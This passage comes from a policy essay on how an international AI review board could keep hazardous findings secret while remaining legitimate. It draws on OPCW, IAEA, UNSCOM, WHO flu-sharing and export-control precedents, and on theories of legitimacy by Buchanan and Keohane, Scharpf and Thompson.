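The rules are much less strict for governments. If a state appears responsible for a leak, the Director-General can ask how it handled the information and raise the matter with the Executive Council. The state is supposed to take legal action against whoever leaked the information, which in effect means punishing its own officials. The OPCW can at least ask for the names of the people who received the information, and an AI board should be able to do the same.

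An attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018 led to the best-known leak. OPCW investigators concluded in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon. Two months later an internal assessment appeared online, casting doubt on whether the gas cylinders had fallen from aircraft, and critics accused the organisation of suppressing dissent. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality. He also said that their views lacked evidence, and a later OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian air force. The leakers may well have been wrong about Douma. But member states can't learn from an investigation into who leaked a document whether the official report treated that document fairly, which was the critics' question.

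#### The confidentiality commission

If a state is unhappy with the Director-General's report on a breach, it can take the dispute to a commission of twenty people. Each member state may nominate one citizen with a background in a field such as law, the chemical industry or data security. Each of the OPCW's five regional groups then chooses four nominees, and the conference of all member states appoints them for two years. Members serve in a personal capacity, can't hold any other office in the OPCW, and must step aside if they have a conflict of interest.

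According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), commission members may serve up to three terms in a row. The twenty current members include citizens of China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom, but no Americans.

The commission first tries to mediate, normally through a panel of five members, one from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision, but a state can't get a binding decision against the OPCW. The commission's registry is at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, outside the OPCW's secretariat, which is sensible because the secretariat may be the party accused.

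The commission had never handled a real dispute by May 2016, nineteen years after it began (OPCW, 2016). In 2024 its members were still practising on invented cases. Serious leaks may be rare, but governments may also prefer to settle such matters quietly, or see little point in a body that can only advise. An AI board could copy the commission's membership rules with some confidence, but states seem never to have used its dispute procedure.

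### Do states share more with a body that keeps secrets?

This secrecy keeps information from member states, so it needs a benefit to justify it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that secrecy helps international organisations obtain information that governments and companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

Publishing a satellite photograph of another country's secret reactor would put pressure on that country, but it would also show what the satellite can see, and the next country might build its reactor underground. Carnegie and Carson call this a *disclosure dilemma*. Germany faced one during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. When it released drone photographs, Serbian leaders learned what others could see and were able to destroy mass graves and scatter the evidence.

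Governments could remove the sensitive details before publishing, but then others have less reason to believe them. Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organisation that receives the details in secret, checks them and announces only its conclusion. The tribunal for Yugoslav war crimes became such an organisation after it adopted rules to protect confidential evidence. The United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

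Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency got better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is more convincing than the second. The IAEA relied more on members' intelligence after 1991, when inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons programme that the agency had missed. The Soviet Union collapsed that year, South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons at about the same time, and the IAEA later gained stronger inspection powers. Any of these could have reduced the number of secret facilities. Governments may also have shared more because Iraq had frightened them. With only one IAEA to study, it is hard to separate the effect of better protection from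 the effects of the other changes.

Secret sharing is also hard to count. If the agency protects its sources well, researchers will miss some of what it receives, so the true increase could be larger than the measured one. Counts of undeclared facilities leave out any that nobody has found.

The book also applies the theory to trade, war crimes and foreign investment, and estimates that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. An AI board with such a process would therefore not be unusual. But Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can share or withhold information to influence who gets investigated. A government might eagerly report a dangerous finding by a rival's laboratory and say nothing about one by its own.

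A vault only makes sharing safer, so the government also needs a reason to share. Governments usually share intelligence about a secret reactor to get another country into trouble. A government would share the water-plant method to get help from developers and equipment makers abroad. A government that is exploiting an encryption flaw may have no reason to share it, however secure the vault is.

### The inspectors in Iraq

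Information can also leave an organisation through the governments that help it. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up UNSCOM, a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies, and borrowed experts, aerial photographs and listening equipment from governments, especially the United States.

Iraq was hiding material from UNSCOM's inspectors, so they began intercepting the radio messages of the units they suspected of moving it. Some of those units also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this operation to collect intelligence for itself. Later reports claimed that American agencies had hidden their own equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone,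 and American officials said they had been helping the inspectors do their job. Butler and the officials could both have been sincere, because a message that revealed where a missile was hidden could also reveal Saddam's location.

The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and UNSCOM never returned. The scandal was one reason, but Iraq had also stopped cooperating and the permanent members of the Security Council were divided. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and after the scandal many governments thought it had been partly right.

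UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM and later edited Iraq's weapons declaration, had staff on the UN's payroll instead of experts on loan. Hans Blix also insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to the commission. Both are good rules for an AI board too, although requiring staff to be on the payroll makes recruitment harder, because experts at companies or national AI institutes would be more willing to come on loan for a year than to resign. Governments might also share less intelligence if they got none back.

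Refusing all intelligence would avoid the problem but leave inspectors able to detect very little. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies but is critical to effective verification.

### Iran's complaints

Iran has objected both to secret evidence against it and to leaks of its own information. The first dispute concerned documents about suspected weapons research, many of which the United States and other countries began giving the IAEA in 2005. Iran called the documents forgeries and asked for copies. The agency showed Iran some of them, but the countries that supplied them didn't let the agency hand over everything. In 2009 the agency acknowledged that these limits made it harder to discuss the matter with Iran in detail.

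The agency gave its main reply in 2011, saying that the information came from more than ten countries as well as its own work and was credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and the Board closed the matter.

The conclusion may be right, but Iran had a fair complaint about the procedure. To show that a document is forged, the accused needs details such as the letterhead, the dates and the names on the distribution list. Those details may also identify the person who stole it. Carnegie and Carson's vault protects that person but makes the accusation harder to answer.

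The dispute over leaks grew much worse in June 2025. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that the decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with the agency's reports. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (Prensa Latina, 2026) reports a still unproven accusation, made in November 2026 by Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that Grossi had passed information to Iran's enemies.

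Journalists do regularly obtain confidential reports about Iran, however. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) drew on one in June, which stated that inspectors hadn't been able to visit the bombed facilities. Since the agency sends these reports to governments, the most likely source is a diplomat rather than an inspector. Such leaks are much less serious than giving Israel a list of targets, but they mean that confidentiality is weakest once member states receive the reports.

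The agency has since struggled to regain access. In June 2026, after a peace memorandum between the United States and Iran, the IAEA held a first technical exchange with Iranian officials about inspections. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports that an Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement with Washington. In September, Iran said the agency's failure to respond to the strikes had caused a crisis of credibility and called demands for routine inspections under continuing attack "irrational", according to *Iran* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Grossi told the Board that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

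Iran's complaints don't show that mistrust is its real reason for keeping inspectors out, because a country with something to hide would make the same complaints. But the agency can't easily disprove them, because much of the evidence about how it handled Iran's information is confidential.

### A secretariat that reads and members that vote

An AI board could give the full finding to a small, cleared secretariat and let member states vote on a summary. If each employee or government that reads the finding has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking it in a year, a leak would be about 11% likely with twelve employees and 30% likely with 35 governments. Twelve employees in one building would also be easier to supervise than 35 foreign ministries.

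But that building would hold every finding, so it would be an attractive target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. Russia was and still is a member of the OPCW. An AI board should keep the most dangerous findings off any network, or leave them at the laboratory for its staff to read there, as the IAEA does with sensitive designs.

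The summary would be enough for many decisions, such as whether to warn water companies now or wait until developers have retrained their models. But members couldn't judge from it whether a redacted paper still reveals the method, so they would just be approving the secretariat's answer.

The members would have to trust the secretariat on several points:

- The method works, at roughly the stated cost.
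- Attackers probably don't have it already.
- The redacted version is safe to send out.
- The summary leaves out nothing that would change a vote.
- No employee has passed the finding to a government.

Independent laboratories could check the first point by repeating the experiment, though this would add readers. The fourth point is the hardest to check, as the elected members of the Security Council found with Iraq's edited declaration. The Douma dispute was largely about the same problem.

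The OPCW's mediation panel is a model for a partial solution. If a member doubted a summary, five independent people, one from each region, could read the full finding and report whether the summary was fair. Five more readers would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 11% to 16%. That added risk seems acceptable for an occasional challenge, but not for every finding. The panel's answer would also have to be binding, unlike the OPCW commission's reports.

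Members could also check the secretariat's work later. On the day a finding arrived, the staff could give every member a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. When the restriction ended, members could confirm that they had the original file and compare it with the summary they had voted on. Staff who expected this check would have a strong reason to write honest summaries. The check would do little for findings that stay secret for decades, and a government that had voted on a misleading summary would learn of the mistake too late to change its vote.

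The board should also assume that the summary will leak, as the IAEA's reports do. If the staff can't write a summary that is both safe to publish and detailed enough to vote on, some of the voters will have to read the finding itself.

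## Objections from states that are left out

A government with no seat on the board wouldn't get even a summary to vote on, yet it would have to live with the members' decisions. Governments in similar positions have complained for decades about the rules on nuclear weapons, biological equipment and flu vaccines. Their reasons have often been selfish, but an AI board would still need to answer their complaints.

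### Unequal status

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep its nuclear weapons, and every other member must promise never to get any. Only five states qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

India had rejected the treaty long before that test. In 1995, Pranab Mukherjee, then foreign minister, reminded the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had objected in 1968 to the treaty's discriminatory character. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, defended India's new nuclear tests and complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. When India stayed away from the treaty's 2000 review conference, Panja, a junior foreign minister, told parliament that lasting non-proliferation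 needed agreements "based upon equality and non-discrimination" (*Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*). Saran, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and International Security*, also objected that there was no "mutuality of obligations" between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

The best reply is that a treaty with one rule for everybody would have had to let everybody arm, because the five nuclear states weren't going to disarm in 1968. Most states without nuclear weapons signed the unequal version, largely because they felt safer if their neighbours signed too. The nuclear states also promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads, so India's complaint about the disarmament promise was reasonable.

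Critics also doubt that discrimination was India's real reason. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, draws on archives to argue that India used idealistic language to cover its national interests. In a top-secret note to the prime minister, *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) wrote that India should judge the treaty by those interests, as it always had. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes a dual strategy in which India built weapons while criticising the rules as discriminatory. This evidence helps predict what India will do, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a government can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real inequality.

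An AI board that divides findings into tiers will also divide states into classes, but it can at least avoid a cut-off date. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nothing India did after the 1967 cut-off could have moved it into the class of recognised nuclear-weapon states. An AI board can instead use criteria that a state could meet later, by improving its security or starting to use the affected equipment.

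### Denial of development

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons. Article III forbids members to help anyone make them. Article X gives members a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's development. The two articles conflict in practice because the same fermenter can be used to grow a vaccine or anthrax.

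The Australia Group is an informal club of exporting countries, most of them rich. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, some of them made with materials bought from Western companies. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that their companies may export only with a licence.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has objected for decades to "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries". It wants states to deal with proliferation through agreements that all of them negotiate. Its members gave up biological weapons in return for, among other things, a right to trade, but a group of exporting countries they didn't choose can still refuse to sell them equipment such as fermenters. In 2021 China took a similar complaint to the UN General Assembly, which passed China's resolution even though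 most Western states opposed it.

Members of the Australia Group reply that Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges them to check their customers. The convention has no inspectors, so an exporter can't rely on anyone else to have checked. Members also say that they refuse few licences. If so, the damage to development is probably small, but outsiders can't confirm this because members share their refusals with one another in confidence. Some companies may also never apply because they expect a refusal.

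India criticised export control groups for years, then joined one of them, the Australia Group, in January 2018. The controls may never have hurt India much, or it may have preferred joining the group to ending the controls. India had a way to join because the group publishes what it expects of new members, although existing members must agree unanimously to admit them.

How far this objection applies to an AI board depends on what the board restricts. The water-plant method has hardly any peaceful use except in defence, so withholding it wouldn't hold back any country's economy. The São Paulo student's cheaper way of training models would be most valuable to countries that can't afford much computing. The draft treaty would ban her method everywhere, and would have to justify that loss to Brazil as worth accepting to prevent superintelligence. A board that dealt only with methods of attack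 could answer the objection much more easily.

### Contribution without return

For decades, countries sent flu samples to a WHO network without charge, so that its laboratories could track the virus and companies could make vaccines. Around the end of 2006 Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending them. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia thought it was giving away samples that would be used to make a vaccine it couldn't afford.

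Indonesian officials also had a procedural complaint. According to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), WHO had stated in 2005 that its laboratories shouldn't pass samples on without the supplying country's permission, and the officials said laboratories had broken that rule. Other countries shared the broader grievance. Thailand's representative told a WHO meeting in 2007 that rich countries would turn the samples into drugs and vaccines and that in a pandemic "they survive and we die" (Down To Earth). According to The Jakarta Post (2008), Indonesia would share samples on three conditions: no commercial use, a share of the benefits, and a signed agreement covering their transfer.

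Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, Indonesians included. The American delegation told the World Health Assembly in May 2007 that countries had to share viruses "without preconditions". Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, a commentary urging strong government action, complained that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 people known to have caught the virus. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people there, foreign laboratories might have noticed too late.

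Fidler also rejects Indonesia's claim to own the virus. Indonesia based the claim on a treaty on biological diversity, whose drafters had in mind plants and animals that countries protect and cultivate, whereas bird flu is a virus that countries try to eliminate. But he accepts that no treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share samples when it stopped doing so.

The eventual agreement reflected valid points on both sides. The Assembly passed a resolution in May 2007 that linked sharing samples to sharing benefits. After four more years of talks, governments agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. WHO (2011) set out the main terms and attached a standard contract for anyone outside WHO's network who receives a sample.

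| Who | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| Countries with cases | Samples, as quickly as they can |
| WHO | Risk assessments for every member state, and a system for tracking each sample |
| Companies that use the network | Half its running costs, or about $28 million a year at 2010 prices |
| Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs | At least two items from a list of six, such as giving WHO 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they make it, or reserving 10% for WHO at an affordable price |
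| Universities and research institutes | Nothing compulsory |

The 10% can vary between 5% and 20%, and disputes under the contract go to binding arbitration. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* reports 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, which together secure about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Of the 76 academic institutions that signed, 29 offered something although they didn't have to. Nobody will know how well the companies keep their promises until there is another flu pandemic, when the companies' own governments may want the vaccine first.

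The framework's contracts cover physical samples, but governments left the genetic sequence of the virus for later discussion. A company that downloads a sequence may be able to start on a vaccine without receiving a sample or signing anything. This gap matters for AI because a hazardous AI finding consists entirely of information, so nobody would have a sample to withhold.

#### The new talks

Governments are now trying to close that gap for other diseases. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement without the annex on access to pathogens and benefit sharing, which would cover sequences as well as samples. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks for another year.

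The African countries want each supplying country to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations before they get access. The EU would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with easier access. Both plans include binding contracts, but the two sides disagree about when a user's obligations should begin. More than 80 states have proposed standard contracts that would apply from the start, while the EU and other industrialised countries worry that this would slow early research and burden small companies.

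*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the September round, Pakistan rejected a system that ran on "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance". The EU's chief negotiator had called such demands a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

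Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, sympathises with the developing countries' aim but thinks they have chosen the wrong way to pursue it. A company that dislikes one country's terms can often get the pathogen elsewhere, and it is hard to prove which sequence went into which product. Love would impose the obligations when a company seeks government approval to sell its vaccine, a step it can't avoid.

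The negotiators still disagree on basic points. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they hadn't settled which pathogens the annex would cover, or whether to leave out flu. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for finishing.

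An AI board could easily repeat the old flu arrangement. Suppose a water company in Nairobi reports a strange intrusion and hands over its logs. Laboratories in California use them to work out the method, which the board then restricts. Kenya might get only a one-line notice, even though it supplied the evidence. It would also have less leverage than Indonesia had, because the same attack would probably turn up somewhere else. For Kenya to get anything back, the founding treaty would have to promise it in advance.

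### Exposure without warning

A state may also suffer an attack that a better-informed government could have warned it about. India, which had no part in running the nuclear non-proliferation system, made a similar complaint. In *'Inadequate At Best Or Permissive At Worst'*, Natwar Singh, then foreign minister, said in 2005 that the system's failures had "imposed costs on India" because much of the secret trade in nuclear technology had flowed into or out of its neighbourhood.

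In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that a state can be cut off from the best AI models for defence while attackers use models that are nearly as good. They cite a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. The testers gave it a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through. It got all the way through once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

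The countries at risk are often far from any frontier laboratory. In 2022, criminals using ransomware hit so much of Costa Rica's government that it declared a national emergency. Almost any formula that allocated seats by technical standing would rank Costa Rica near the bottom.

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that wider access risks a leak, which would do the most damage in countries with the worst defences. They can also cite Woodward and Rogoyski, who point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A poor country would usually gain more from fixing those than from reading secret papers.

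The first reply is a strong argument against sending Costa Rica the method but a weaker one against telling it which settings to change. The second is right about most attacks but doesn't help when the board knows about an attack and the victim doesn't. This objection is the hardest to answer, because a state that makes it may want only to know what the board already knows about a danger to its own people, rather than status, trade or a share of anyone's profits.

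### What governments say about AI

China has made the most use of the complaint about exclusion. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. But China also restricts exports, and in 2020 it put some AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms, on its export control list. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it could withhold its companies' future models, which would hurt countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against US restrictions.

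India mainly emphasizes access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". In Kigali that April, dozens of African governments and the African Union backed a declaration calling for a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

In Europe and Canada, the main worry is that Washington could cut off access. Canada was among the few countries that had Mythos when the American order of June 2026 arrived. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada had gained it only earlier that month, and that Canadians took the order as a sign that middle powers needed guarantees. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

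The excluded governments mostly want computing power, models and training. Few seem to have asked for other countries' hazardous findings, perhaps because a government can't easily ask for a finding it hasn't heard of. The closest example of such a request is the European complaint about encryption in December 2026.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report with many Chinese contributors, comes closer to the subject. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The report reviews how well 24 countries are prepared for AI risks and finds marked gaps in reporting incidents and in sharing risk information across borders. It recommends joint incident response and help with capacity building. Its contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent as well as Western academics, but it doesn't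 represent any government's position.

### What excluded states can do

An excluded state can withhold its data, refuse inspections, build its own systems or help set up a rival body. If it does any of these, it is hard to establish that exclusion was the reason.

Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples is the clearest case. The grievance came before the refusal, officials gave it as their reason, and their conditions matched it. Elbe (2010) similarly writes that several developing countries began to question sample sharing once they realised they were likely to miss out on scarce drugs and vaccines. Indonesia's refusal also worked to some extent. Fidler writes that experts already knew poor countries lacked flu vaccine, but that the refusal changed the politics.

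The evidence on inspections is weaker. India has never accepted the inspections of all its nuclear facilities that the treaty requires of states without weapons, but the archives suggest that it also wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Iran complained about leaks and secret evidence for years, yet it suspended cooperation only after it was bombed. Any government thinking of staying outside an AI board will also know that India eventually gained from refusing. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their usual conditions, so it could buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty.

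Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation as their example of states building their own systems. They argue that the United States' ability to deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou. That was surely part of the reason, but Russia and China would have wanted their own military systems anyway, and Europe also wanted business for its aerospace companies.

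The same caution applies to national AI programmes. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion in 2025. The American order of June 2026 can't have caused either, though it may make others spend more. The money would not bring independence either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of such projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and they conclude that no third country is on course to match the United States and China.

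But a state can find hazards without a frontier laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to test models costs tens of millions of dollars a year. An excluded state that spent this could discover the water-plant method for itself, and it would not have promised to keep the method secret. The board's members therefore have a selfish reason to let more states in.

China proposed a rival organisation eight months after a network of AI safety institutes launched without it. But China had already denounced "exclusive groups" in October 2023, before that network existed and a year after the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. Exclusion may have pushed China towards its own organisation, but a country that wants to lead would have reasons to set one up even if it had been invited to join the others.

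### What a board could offer

#### Guaranteed defensive information

The flu framework gives every member state WHO's risk assessments, whether or not it supplied any samples. An AI board could likewise promise defensive instructions to every member state that uses the affected equipment, and bargain only over everything else. It could also bar governments with a seat from starting to protect their own plants until exposed states outside the board have the same instructions. Those governments would then have a reason to share the instructions quickly. Under this rule, the EU's cybersecurity agency wouldn't have had to wait for Mythos while others were already using it.

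A few governments with poor security would still have to accept visiting engineers instead of documents. The board would also need to know who uses which equipment, and a government might hesitate to give a list of its vulnerable water plants to a board that includes its rivals, because the list would be useful to an attacker. The government could instead keep the list and check the board's notices against it, as long as each notice named the equipment.

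#### Rotating and observer seats

A rotating seat gives a state some influence over the rules but is a poor way to warn it of dangerous findings, because one may arrive while the state is off the board. Inviting states when a case concerns them would be better. Article 31 of the UN Charter lets a country that isn't on the Security Council join a discussion, without a vote, if the Council thinks its interests are specially affected.

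An invitation would itself reveal information about the finding. If the board suddenly called in five countries that all used the same brand of controller, their officials could guess that the controller was vulnerable. Invitations are therefore safer once the defence has gone out, when the board has to decide how long to keep the method secret. The affected states would know best how many of their plants still needed work. Syria complained in 2002 that it had to judge a text with pages missing, but a state can say how quickly it can replace its equipment without seeing the method.

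#### Criteria for moving up a tier

In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Eighteen close allies were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle tier, and several middle-tier countries protested. The published rules named the top-tier countries but gave no criteria for joining them, so Poland couldn't tell what it would have to do to move up. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before the main parts took effect.

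The criteria for access also have to test whether a state can keep secrets. The United Arab Emirates gained more access to American technology by accepting limits on its cooperation with China, a condition that had more to do with political alignment than with secrecy. A review board could instead ask whether a ministry has a secure room, vets its staff and reports breaches. If the board turned a state down, it would have to name the requirement the state had failed.

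Who applies the criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. China has been able to block India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016 because the group admits members by consensus. A safer rule would move a state up when independent assessors find that it meets the criteria, unless a large majority of members votes against it. The United States and China would probably resist this rule for access to the hazardous method itself, but might accept it for access to the defence, where they have less to lose.

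#### Help in meeting the criteria

Criteria that only rich states can meet would still exclude poorer ones. Under the flu framework, WHO and countries with advanced laboratories help other countries' laboratories qualify as reference laboratories in the network, but the text only "urges" those countries to help. One useful but very small result was a training workshop that WHO ran with the University of Siena for 13 participants from 12 countries, including Indonesia and Vietnam.

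The funding arrangement is the more promising part of the precedent. Flu companies pay half the network's costs because they profit from it. AI developers could pay a similar share of a fund for secure rooms, staff training and new equipment in poorer countries, since their models create much of the risk. A secure room and a few trained staff should cost far less than a national testing institute.

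Based on Love's argument about leverage, a government that wants the fund to exist could require developers to contribute to it as a condition of selling AI models in its market. Kenya's market alone is too small for a developer to worry about, but India's, or that of the African Union's members together, might be large enough. The requirement wouldn't affect developers that give their models away and sell nothing, and in the water case those are the developers whose models cause the problem.

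## Standards of legitimacy for secret decisions

A state outside the board could receive every defensive instruction on time and still have no way to tell whether the board's decisions were right, so it would have reason to respect them only if the board were legitimate. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed several standards of legitimacy, but mostly for institutions that work publicly, and a secret board has trouble meeting nearly all of them.

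### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, set out a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They define a legitimate body as one with the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. People subject to a legitimate body's rules have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule. For example, someone who agreed to a club's rules on joining has such a reason to follow even the rules that seem pointless.

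A secret board depends more than an open one on people respecting its decisions because of who made them and how. A government can read a trade rule and follow it because the rule is sensible, but a water company in Nairobi can't read the restricted paper to judge whether the board decided well.

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards. If a body needed the consent of every state, any tyranny could veto it. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak country may join only because it can't afford to stay out, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Giving everyone in the world an equal say would be fairer, but the institutions for that don't exist. Their own standard has five parts:

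| Standard | What a body has to do | How a review board might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent | Keep the agreement of democratic states that respect rights | Two governments change the treaty and the other members can't vote |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security | The board keeps leaving people exposed to attacks it knows about |
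| Comparative benefit | Provide something that no feasible alternative would provide much better | Other laboratories soon publish the same findings anyway |
| Institutional integrity | Roughly follow its own procedures and pursue its own goals | Members use restricted findings for attacks |
| Transparency | Let outsiders learn enough to contest its performance and its rules | Nobody outside knows that the board has restricted anything |

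A body can be legitimate without fully meeting every standard or being fully just. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that a body must provide some good just because it could. On that view, a board wouldn't have to protect every water plant in the world. But if it has stopped a researcher from publishing a warning, it has deprived people of that warning, and it is hard to see how it could avoid a duty to replace it.

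Transparency is the hardest standard for a secret board to meet. Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution is effective, but they can tell whether it releases the information they would need to judge. If it persistently refuses, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate, just as a buyer suspects a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. A review board refuses such requests as part of its job, but it could let an inspector whom outsiders trust examine its work without releasing the hazardous details to the public.

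### Participation and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) divides democratic legitimacy into two parts, which he links to Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". *Input* legitimacy comes from participation, because people have reason to obey decisions that express their own wishes. *Output* legitimacy comes from solving problems that people can't solve alone, which also gives them reason to obey the government.

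Respecting everyone's wishes can conflict with solving the problem. Consensus does the first but may prevent any solution. Majority rule gets more done, but the minority needs protection, and Scharpf thinks it has good reason to accept defeat only if the majority cares about its welfare too. Citizens of one country may trust each other that much, but rival governments on a review board probably wouldn't. The losing side in a 20–15 vote would therefore have less reason to accept the result than it would in a national parliament.

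Participation also fails when a decision affects people who had no part in it. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those rates. Similarly, in December 2026 the Germans had to accept the decision about encryption that Americans had made.

In a later essay, Scharpf gives results priority, because the basic reason for having a government is to achieve what people can't achieve alone. That standard might suit a secret board, since very few people can take part in its decisions, but the board's results are hidden too. If nobody attacks the water plants, secrecy may have worked, or the method may never have been much of a threat. Judging boards by the number of attacks would also favor a useless board over a competent one. A board that withheld only harmless papers would have a perfect record because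 none of its secrets could lead to an attack, while a board that correctly identified the dangerous papers would occasionally lose one to a leak.

A secret board would have to get much of its legitimacy from the way it works. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this "throughput", including the efficiency, accountability and openness of what happens between participation and results.

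### Publicly justifying a secret

In his 1999 essay *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that people can't evaluate some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). For example, showing the public the water-plant method so they could debate whether to withhold it would already disclose it.

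Thompson's solution is to make the rules for secrecy public instead of the secrets themselves. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls this "second-order publicity" and gives the example of undercover agents. Americans know that their government spies on foreign terrorists and hides its agents' names, and they can approve of the practice without knowing the names. In the same way, governments and the public could debate which kinds of AI findings a board may restrict, for how long and on whose vote, before the board has any findings.

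Thompson also held that some of the best reasons for secrecy are the same as the reasons for openness. Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, develops this idea in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), arguing that the process that gives citizens a right to government records also determines what the government may withhold. In the water case, people near the plants have an interest in not being poisoned, which is a reason both to publish the defence and to hide the method.

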